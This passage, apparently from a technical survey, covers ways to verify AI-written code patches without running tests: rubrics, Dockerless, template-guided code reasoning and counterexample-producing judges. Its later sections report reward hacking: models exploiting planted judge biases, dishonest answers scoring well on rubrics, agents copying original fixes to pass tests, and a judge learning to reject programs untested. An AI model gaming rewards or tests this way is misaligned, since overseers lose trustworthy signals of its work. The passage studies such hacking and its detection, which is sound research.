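One such area is web pages, where appearance matters as well as function. Each page's checklist has 25.9 items on average. A judge that read the code and looked at screenshots missed faults that appear only in use, such as a broken menu, so the team built one that operates the page in a browser and scores what happens. They fine-tuned an intermediate version of Qwen-Plus on the best of four attempts, as chosen by this judge, which raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

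The Qwen team also uses rubrics to filter training examples for larger projects, in which an agent builds a complete program from a written description. Another agent turns the description into a checklist, examines the program and scores it. Training on the programs that agent approved worked better than training on the same number chosen at random. This is the closest the team comes to training on agent-written rubrics, but the evaluating agent also runs the code. Its first version often only read the code and passed programs that looked right but didn't work, so the team instructed it to write and run tests.

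## Agents that inspect the repository for each patch

A rubric agent explores the repository once, before it sees any patch. The main alternative is an agent that explores the repository for each patch it judges. This takes more computation per patch, but the agent can look up code that is relevant only to that patch.

### How Dockerless scores a patch

Zeng and colleagues introduced Dockerless in June 2026 as a replacement for tests in training. It takes the issue, the reference patch and the patch under review, and works in three steps:

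1. A model reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions. They ask where the fix belongs, what the code should do, which tests would confirm that it works, or what else might break.
2. A separate sub-agent investigates each question, and the sub-agents work in parallel. Each one searches the repository with read-only commands such as `grep` and returns an answer, citing files and line numbers.
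3. The model reads the issue, both patches and the answers. It then writes a single token, 1 if the patch resolves the issue and 0 if it doesn't.

The score reflects how strongly the model prefers one token to the other. Before a language model picks a token, it gives each option a number called a logit. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the logits for 1 and 0, then

score = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₀ + e^ℓ₁)

With ℓ₁ = 2 and ℓ₀ = 0, for example, the score is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Equal logits give 0.5.

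One of the team's examples is a patch for a Matplotlib issue about the color of a label beside a chart's axis. The patch passed the tests, but it used a single inline expression, while the developer's fix introduced a helper variable. A text-similarity measure gave the patch 0.468, and a trained classifier called the DeepSWE Verifier gave it 0.035. Dockerless gave it 0.996 after its sub-agents examined the code that sets up both axes.

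According to the published prompts, only the model in step 3 receives the patch under review. The question writer and the sub-agents receive the issue and the reference patch. Their exploration is therefore much like a rubric agent's, except that Dockerless repeats it for every patch and starts from the reference patch. If a patch calls a function that the reference patch doesn't use, nothing directs a sub-agent to look that function up.

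### Learning from verdicts that match the tests

A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes the questions, investigates them and gives the verdict. It was trained to imitate a larger model, GLM-5, doing all three tasks on patches with known test results. The training data includes only GLM-5 trajectories whose verdicts matched the tests. It excludes investigations of fewer than 4 or more than 30 turns, and has at most four failing patches for each passing one. After filtering, it covers 3,700 issues from SWE-Gym and Multi-SWE-RL.

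Dockerless can therefore score patches for a repository that has no working environment, but its training relied on environments that other teams had built. It may also have learned to repeat the tests' errors, which Zhang and colleagues found to be common in SWE-Gym. When a test is wrong, the filter discards GLM-5's correct verdicts and keeps its incorrect ones. A verifier that can see the reference patch could then learn, for example, to reject a patch because its warning is worded differently from the developer's.

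### How much the exploration adds

Zeng and colleagues measured AUC on 500 patches from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. Half of the patches in each set had passed the tests. The table compares Dockerless with the strongest verifiers of the other types:

| Verifier | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 0.721 |
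| GPT-5.4 as a direct judge | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| Kimi-K2.5 as a direct judge | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| DeepSWE Verifier (trained classifier) | 0.667 | 0.629 |

The direct judges also had the reference patch, so they are a fairer comparison than the trained classifiers, which other teams built to work without one.

Dockerless achieves most of its performance without exploring the repository. When it judged patches without asking any questions, its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was still 0.783, higher than GPT-5.4's. Asking four questions raised the AUC to 0.810, while six gave 0.796 and eight gave 0.803. An AUC based on 500 patches has a standard error of about 0.02, so the 0.027 gain from exploration is uncertain, although testing every version on the same patches makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The test may also overstate the benefit of exploration, because the model was trained to judge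 patches with answers to its questions. A model trained to judge without them might score above 0.783.

These are also pooled AUCs, so they can't be set beside the 0.826 that Gerek and colleagues measured within tasks for their rubrics.

### Training an agent on its scores

The team used Dockerless in two stages of training a coding agent, another copy of Qwen3.5-9B. They first collected 16,000 rollouts in a plain Linux image with no project software installed, and fine-tuned the agent on the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest. They then ran GRPO for 50 steps with groups of eight rollouts, using the average of two Dockerless scores as the reward.

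The last column below adds up the resolved tasks that the percentages imply, assuming that the team used the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro:

| Agent | Verified (500 tasks) | Multilingual (300) | Pro (731) | Total resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% | 658 |
| Fine-tuned on 4,000 random rollouts | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% | 658 |
| Fine-tuned on Dockerless's top 4,000 | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% | 704 |
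| Then GRPO with the DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% | 694 |
| Or GRPO with Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% | 717 |
| Or GRPO with real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% | 727 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that training without environments matches training with them. The final scores are close, but they would have been close even if the reward used without environments had not improved the agent at all. GRPO with real tests resolved only 23 more tasks than the agent it started from, a gain of 1.5 points overall.

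Chance could also account for the differences between the rewards. If two agents got different results on 250 of the 1,531 tasks, chance alone would typically shift the gap between them by about √250 ≈ 16 tasks. The agent trained with Dockerless solved 10 fewer tasks than the one trained on real tests and 13 more than its own starting point. Its 23-task lead over the agent trained with the DeepSWE Verifier is only suggestive. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs, and the team reports one result per agent. The agent trained on real tests also worked in full environments during training, so it differed from the others in more than its reward.

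The evidence for Dockerless as a filter is stronger. A model fine-tuned on the 4,000 rollouts it ranked highest resolved 46 more tasks than one fine-tuned on 4,000 random rollouts, which resolved the same number as before training. A model fine-tuned on rollouts from full environments resolved 693 tasks, slightly fewer than the one trained on Dockerless's selection.

Working without an environment may hurt performance more in languages that need compiling. Among the fine-tuned agents, the one that learned from full environments did 7.0 points better on Rust and 13.3 points better on C. The team suggests that it learned something from compiler errors that it could not have learned from reading code. But they dismiss gaps in the other direction, 13.3 points on TypeScript and 8.3 on C++, because those languages had only 30 and 12 tasks. The C result may be no more reliable.

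Dockerless needs a reference patch. This isn't a problem when training on resolved issues, which already have one, but it means that Dockerless, unlike a rubric, can't be used to choose among attempts at an open issue.

### Reading code without running it

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, March 2026) tested an agent that does see the patch while it explores. The agent can read the whole repository and run small Python scripts to check how the language behaves, but it can't run the project's code or look at the git history. It has to predict whether two patches for the same issue would get the same test results.

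The main idea is a template that the agent must fill in before it answers. The agent states what each patch changes, then traces each test through the code and predicts whether it passes with each patch. If the agent decides that the patches differ, it must name a test whose result differs between them.

A Django task shows why the tracing matters. The issue concerns two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. One patch contains this line:

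`return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`

An agent without the template judged the patch equivalent to a correct one because it assumed that the patch used Python's built-in `format`, which would correctly turn the year 476 into "76". With the template, the agent searched for the definition and found that the same file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when it receives a number.

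On 170 pairs that the team had chosen for their difficulty, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% and its steps per pair from 10 to 28. The published percentages work out to an increase from 78 to 93 correct answers on the 100 equivalent pairs, but only from 55 to 58 on the 70 pairs that differed. The template therefore helped mainly by stopping the agent from objecting to harmless differences, and did little to help it notice harmful ones.

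The second experiment is closer to what a verifier does. The agent compared 200 patches, half of them correct, with the reference patch. It could also read the designated tests.

| How the model worked | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explored the repository freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
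| Explored and filled in the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

For Opus 4.5, free exploration was no better than a single call with the changed files. The template added 6 points, or 12 patches. The remaining errors came from incomplete tracing, from guessing what outside libraries do when their source code wasn't available, and from spotting a real difference but deciding it didn't matter.

Accuracy was well below 93% under harder conditions. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of template with newer models on newer tasks, without the reference patch. On 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live, half of which had passed the tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 68.8% of the time with the template and 69.5% without it. The weaker GLM-5 scored 53.1% with it and 54.7% without. On 200 patches from DeepSWE, a benchmark unrelated to the classifier above, MiniMax M2.5 with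 the template failed to identify any of the 100 bad patches. These are single runs, and the researchers had picked tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed, so the drop from 93% has several possible causes.

In their own method, He and colleagues use ordinary software to control how the agent fills in the template. The agent submits one entry at a time, and the software blocks a final "accept" until the agent has cited code for each test it traced, rechecked its least certain prediction and accounted for the tests it did not trace. This raised GLM-5's accuracy on SWE-bench-Live to 63.0%, mostly because the model rejected more bad patches. Opus 4.8's accuracy hardly changed, at 70.8%. The software can confirm that a cited line exists, but not that it supports the agent's claim.

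### Rewarding counterexamples

An agent that is allowed to run code can reject a program and prove it is wrong by giving an input that makes it fail. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues trained a judge called Arbiter to do this in October 2026. Arbiter judges solutions to programming contest problems, which are single programs rather than patches to a repository.

Arbiter receives the problem statement and one program, and can write and run its own tests. It returns a verdict, a diagnosis and, for most suspected faults, a short script that generates an input. A separate system then checks that the input follows the problem's rules and compares the program's output with what a reference solution would allow. Arbiter has no access to that solution or the official tests.

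Deng and colleagues first tried rewarding correct verdicts alone. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model learned to reject programs without testing them. It went from 4.9 tool calls per program to less than one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58% while its reward rose. The final reward for a faulty program depends mostly on evidence:

| What Arbiter achieves | Reward added |
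|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Supplies a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Generates an input that obeys the rules | 0.10 |
| Makes the program fail with that input | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earns the full 1.00, because no single input can prove a program correct. Arbiter can therefore earn full marks by guessing that a program is correct. Penalizing wrong acceptances raised the share of its acceptances that were right on hard problems from 77.8% to 81.0%, but lowered the share of correct programs it recognized from 76.7% to 62.9%. The team left the penalty out.

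Training raised Arbiter's accuracy from 71.4% to 87.4% on 900 programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Two thirds of those programs are faulty, so rejecting everything would have scored 67%. Across this set and a second collection of faulty programs, the share of faulty programs that Arbiter made fail with a valid input rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. A working counterexample also suggests that the explanation is correct. Three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses, and Arbiter's inputs made the program fail for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones.

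A valid counterexample is stronger evidence than a passing test suite, and Arbiter gets an extra 0.10 for breaking a program that passed the official tests. Counterexamples are rarely as conclusive in repository work, because an issue often leaves open which inputs are legal and which outputs are right, while a contest problem defines both exactly. To get around this in their audit, Zhang and colleagues counted a script as a counterexample only if the original code and the reference patch gave the same output and the suspect patch gave a different one. That rule catches patches that break existing behavior but misses those that only partly fix the bug.

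Crashes are easier because recognizing one doesn't require a reference solution. He and colleagues gave GLM-5 475 warnings about possible crashes in Java projects. For 293 of them, it produced a program that triggered the crash. The work also covered warnings about unreleased resources. It cost an average of $3.66 per warning and required projects that would build and run.

### Exploring once or for every patch

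No published study has run a repository rubric and a per-patch inspector on the same patches, so any comparison of the two designs has to rely on separate experiments.

A rubric costs about $0.25 to write for each task, plus half a cent for each patch it is used to score. The best figures for inspection come from Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026). *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* tested three Claude models on reviewing patches inside working Django repositories. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 8.6 cents per review, averaged over three effort settings. At that price, inspection is cheaper than a rubric for up to three patches, but 16 patches would cost $1.38 to inspect and $0.33 to score with a rubric. Claude Haiku 5.5 did the same reviews for less than half a cent each, which is about the cost of scoring a patch against a finished rubric. None of these figures includes the cost of building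 the environments.

Inspection adds little to training time. Dockerless took about 180 seconds per rollout, or 7.2% of the total, while the coding agent's attempt took 2,308 seconds.

A rubric holds every patch for a task to the same criteria. Dockerless writes new questions each time it scores a patch, so two patches for the same issue may get different scores because the sub-agents looked in different places. A patch's score changes in a similar way when an agent rewrites the rubric. Dockerless averages two passes to steady the reward but doesn't report how large this effect is. With groups of eight rollouts, the two passes require 32 to 64 sub-agent investigations per issue, none of which depends on the patch. Collecting the answers once and reusing them would save most of that work and give every patch the same evidence.

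Averaging several separate inspections helps if their errors differ, whereas averaging repeated judgments against one shared rubric doesn't correct for anything the rubric omits.

**Problems that no criterion covers.** Inspection has its clearest advantage with problems that a rubric doesn't anticipate, provided that the agent sees the patch while it explores. A rubric agent probably wouldn't guess that a patch would call `format` in a file that redefines it. An inspector could also have opened the broken Astropy file that a rubric judge accepted. Omissions are especially hard to see from a diff. In a small test in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that saw only the patch accepted all nine patches that left out a required case. Dockerless gets only part of this advantage, because its final model can notice an unexpected problem in the patch but can't go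 back to the repository to check it.

Inspectors miss a great deal even with full access to the repository. Shen and colleagues chose 90 patches that had passed the designated tests in SWE-bench Verified. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The inspectors could read and run the repository and write their own tests, but they had no reference patch.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
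|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

When the reviewers did reject a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the stricter tests had caught. They rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews. The patches were unusually hard to judge because the designated tests had already removed those with obvious faults. The labels are also debatable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behavior that the failing test checks. Without those 32, higher effort no longer clearly helped any of the three models.

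## When training exploits the rubric

Most comparisons of rubric scores with test results have used patches from agents that were never trained on rubric scores. Gerek and colleagues scored patches from fifteen systems, all submitted by December 2025, before anyone had published rubrics of this kind for repository code. When agents are trained on rubric scores, any behavior that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it improves the patches. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the work does not improve.

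### Why a good ranking may not last

Suppose one failing patch in a hundred has a feature that makes the judge score it above every passing patch. This lowers the verifier's AUC by at most 0.01, so comparing scores with test results would hardly reveal the problem.

Training on the same scores is riskier. Suppose eight equally bad rollouts each deserve 0.6, but one scores 0.8 because it has the feature. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38, so training makes the feature more common. If most failing patches eventually have it, the verifier will rank most of them above the passing ones.

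Such a feature can exploit either source of error described earlier. The judge may credit a criterion that the patch doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores is random and largely averages out over many rollouts, while bias consistently favors certain features, such as a confident tone. Under one definition, hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while true quality stays level or falls. That definition is about bias from the judge's preferences, but a missing criterion has the same effect. Averaging repeated judgments reduces only the noise.

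### Planting a known bias

True quality is hard to measure, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, a training setup with a known bias. One judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and on health questions, rewarding one of four such features in each run.

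The model learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. The combined reward kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. In the other two runs, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover.

Hacking began between step 68 and step 478. It began by step 116 in three runs, two that rewarded particular words and one that rewarded phrases of blessing. These features were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. When the reward was for a particular format, hacking began at step 301. When it was for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, hacking took at least 460 steps to begin in both domains. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a training run can look healthy for hundreds of steps before hacking starts.

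The damage varied with the planted feature. Training without one raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%. Training that rewarded particular words raised it only to 44.4%, and training that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1%. On an instruction-following benchmark, all three models that had learned to hack ended below their starting score.

The team also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs, using only the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics. It found roughly where hacking began in all six runs, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

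### When the judge is too generous

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied hacking without planting a bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

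Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
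| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Checking a judge before training can therefore give false reassurance. When GPT-4o-mini graded the untrained model's medical answers, only 10.3% of its verdicts gave credit that the panel would have refused. By the end of training, most of its new credits were wrong.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

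The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when only part of a compound requirement was met (36.0%), treated something unstated as if it were there (34.6%), or accepted a loosely related point (29.4%). GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. The first kind should be less common with repository rubrics, since each criterion is supposed to state one property. The second kind is more worrying for runtime criteria, because the diff often lacks the code needed to check them.

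A three-model panel takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that takes less. They had the model in training write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. It can suggest when to stop training, but it can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric it was given.

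### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared answers from before and after training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The rubrics help explain why, since criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. The team did not test whether rebalancing the criteria would prevent these problems.

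These results seem to conflict with the same model's rising HealthBench score. But 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also on criteria that reward including something, so the benchmark may miss the same problems. The panel could be wrong too, since models judging without a rubric may mark down long answers that a doctor would find useful.

A rubric can also directly reward the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions, many about health, that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question required the probability that a drug prevents an illness, but the evidence included no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full credit for answering zero, even though the lack of trials doesn't show that the drug has no effect.

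The team had Claude Opus 5 write answers designed to score well on rubrics from eleven models, including Opus 5 itself. On 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. Opus 5 also judged which answers were dishonest, and the results depended heavily on how that check was configured. With the same 45 rubrics and the same answers, three configurations gave rates of 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6%.

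These were deliberate attacks on individual rubrics, so the rates don't predict what training would do. Still, software issues often leave the required behavior open, and a rubric agent can fill the gap with a guess. For example, the rubric for django-16667 required a return value that the issue never specified.

### Removing random criteria during training

To make shortcuts less dependable, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. All rollouts for the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward whenever that criterion is absent.

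They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score answers to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. These are Sonnet's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

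| Model | Domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout never lowered the score at these rates, but it only slowed the decline. The largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping early would have worked better, since that model peaked at 67.5% even without dropout, about ten points above its average late in training with dropout. But knowing when to stop takes a trustworthy second judge, and Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

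Dropping 60% of the criteria gave the largest model a slightly lower late medical score than dropping none. The score was lower still, at 27.0%, with an existing method that instead gives more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differ most. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because if two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further in both domains and at all three sizes. This could matter for code, since rubric agents sometimes write overlapping criteria even when told not to.

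Dropout is particularly risky for code, where one missing requirement can make a patch useless. In the calendar example, removing the criterion about the year 1900 puts the faulty patch ahead. Other training steps would remove other criteria and partly cancel this out, but with only about ten criteria per rubric, the reward could become very noisy. No one has published a test of dropout on repository tasks.

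### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a missing requirement. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, introduced in October 2026, looks for missing and vague criteria before training begins:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms the defect.
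3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch it.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds. The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 73.97% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible defects without writing a full answer, so the full answers seem to matter.

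Two of the nine sets contain programming questions, but neither contains repository patches. Accuracy rose from 69.18% to 72.60% on one and from 69.03% to 71.71% on the other. The percentages imply that the first set has about 73 pairs, so its gain is only two or three pairs.

The team then trained three small models on 2,000 real chat queries. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, including every measure that corrects for length or style. These results are only indirect evidence about hacking, because the team did not report whether the training reward and an independent measure of quality diverged.

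Adapting the method to code would mean writing bad patches that satisfy the rubric. If the project can be run, a test could confirm the defect. Otherwise, a model would have to find the defect by reading the code, and it might miss the same runtime faults as the judge.

### Agents exploit tests too

Tests have more than accidental defects, because an agent can learn to pass them without solving the task as intended. *The Verification Horizon* reports what happened when Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model on test results, with and without a monitor that reads each trajectory. The monitor lowers the reward when it detects a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. The team kept adding new shortcuts to its list during training. These are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

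| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor looks better when judged by tests alone. The improvement in the first row may be somewhat overstated, though, because the same kind of monitor influenced the training and counted the shortcuts, and it treats any shortcut it can't recognize as legitimate work.

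Agents can also exploit tests without tampering or copying. *SpecBench* (2026) examines programs of 1,500 to 110,000 lines and attributes the hacking it finds to features built in isolation. Such features can pass individual tests without working together as a system.

### What protects rubrics for code

The closest evidence of rubric hacking in code comes from web pages. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained a model on scores from judges that only read the code and looked at screenshots, and the model learned to raise its score by writing ever longer code. Training with a judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this and led to better results on test tasks. This suggests that rubric hacking isn't limited to medical and scientific prose, though a web page has much more room for padding than a 30-line bug fix.

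Repository rubrics also discourage padding. File-change criteria penalize unnecessary edits, and Raghavendra and colleagues reserve nearly a quarter of their criteria for integrity. Integrity criteria barely distinguish passing patches from failing ones today, but they may be more useful in training than this suggests, because a rule against weakening tests has little effect until an agent starts weakening them. But such rules cover only the damage that the rubric agent anticipates.

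The repository studies used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 as judges. GPT-5 agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 92.6% of medical criteria, about the same rate as GPT-OSS-120B. If that agreement carries over to code, missing criteria may be a bigger problem than generous judging. But agreement on medical prose is weak evidence of how well a judge can infer what a patch will do when it runs.

Hiding the trajectory from the judge protects it from an agent's claims of success, except those in code comments. But it also hides evidence of cheating. If an agent copies the original fix, the patch looks excellent in a diff, so a team would need a separate monitor that reads the trajectory. The scorer used by Han and colleagues reads the trajectory, so it lacks this protection against persuasion.

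As a different safeguard, their reward always scores a passing rollout higher than a failing one. This doesn't help when every rollout in a group passes or every one fails, because the rubric alone then determines which behavior training reinforces.

Training on rubrics without this safeguard doesn't always fail. In the repository experiment by Yao and colleagues described earlier, training on rubric scores alone worked at least as well as training on tests. But the team had first tuned its rubrics against test results, which may have removed some of the easiest criteria to exploit.
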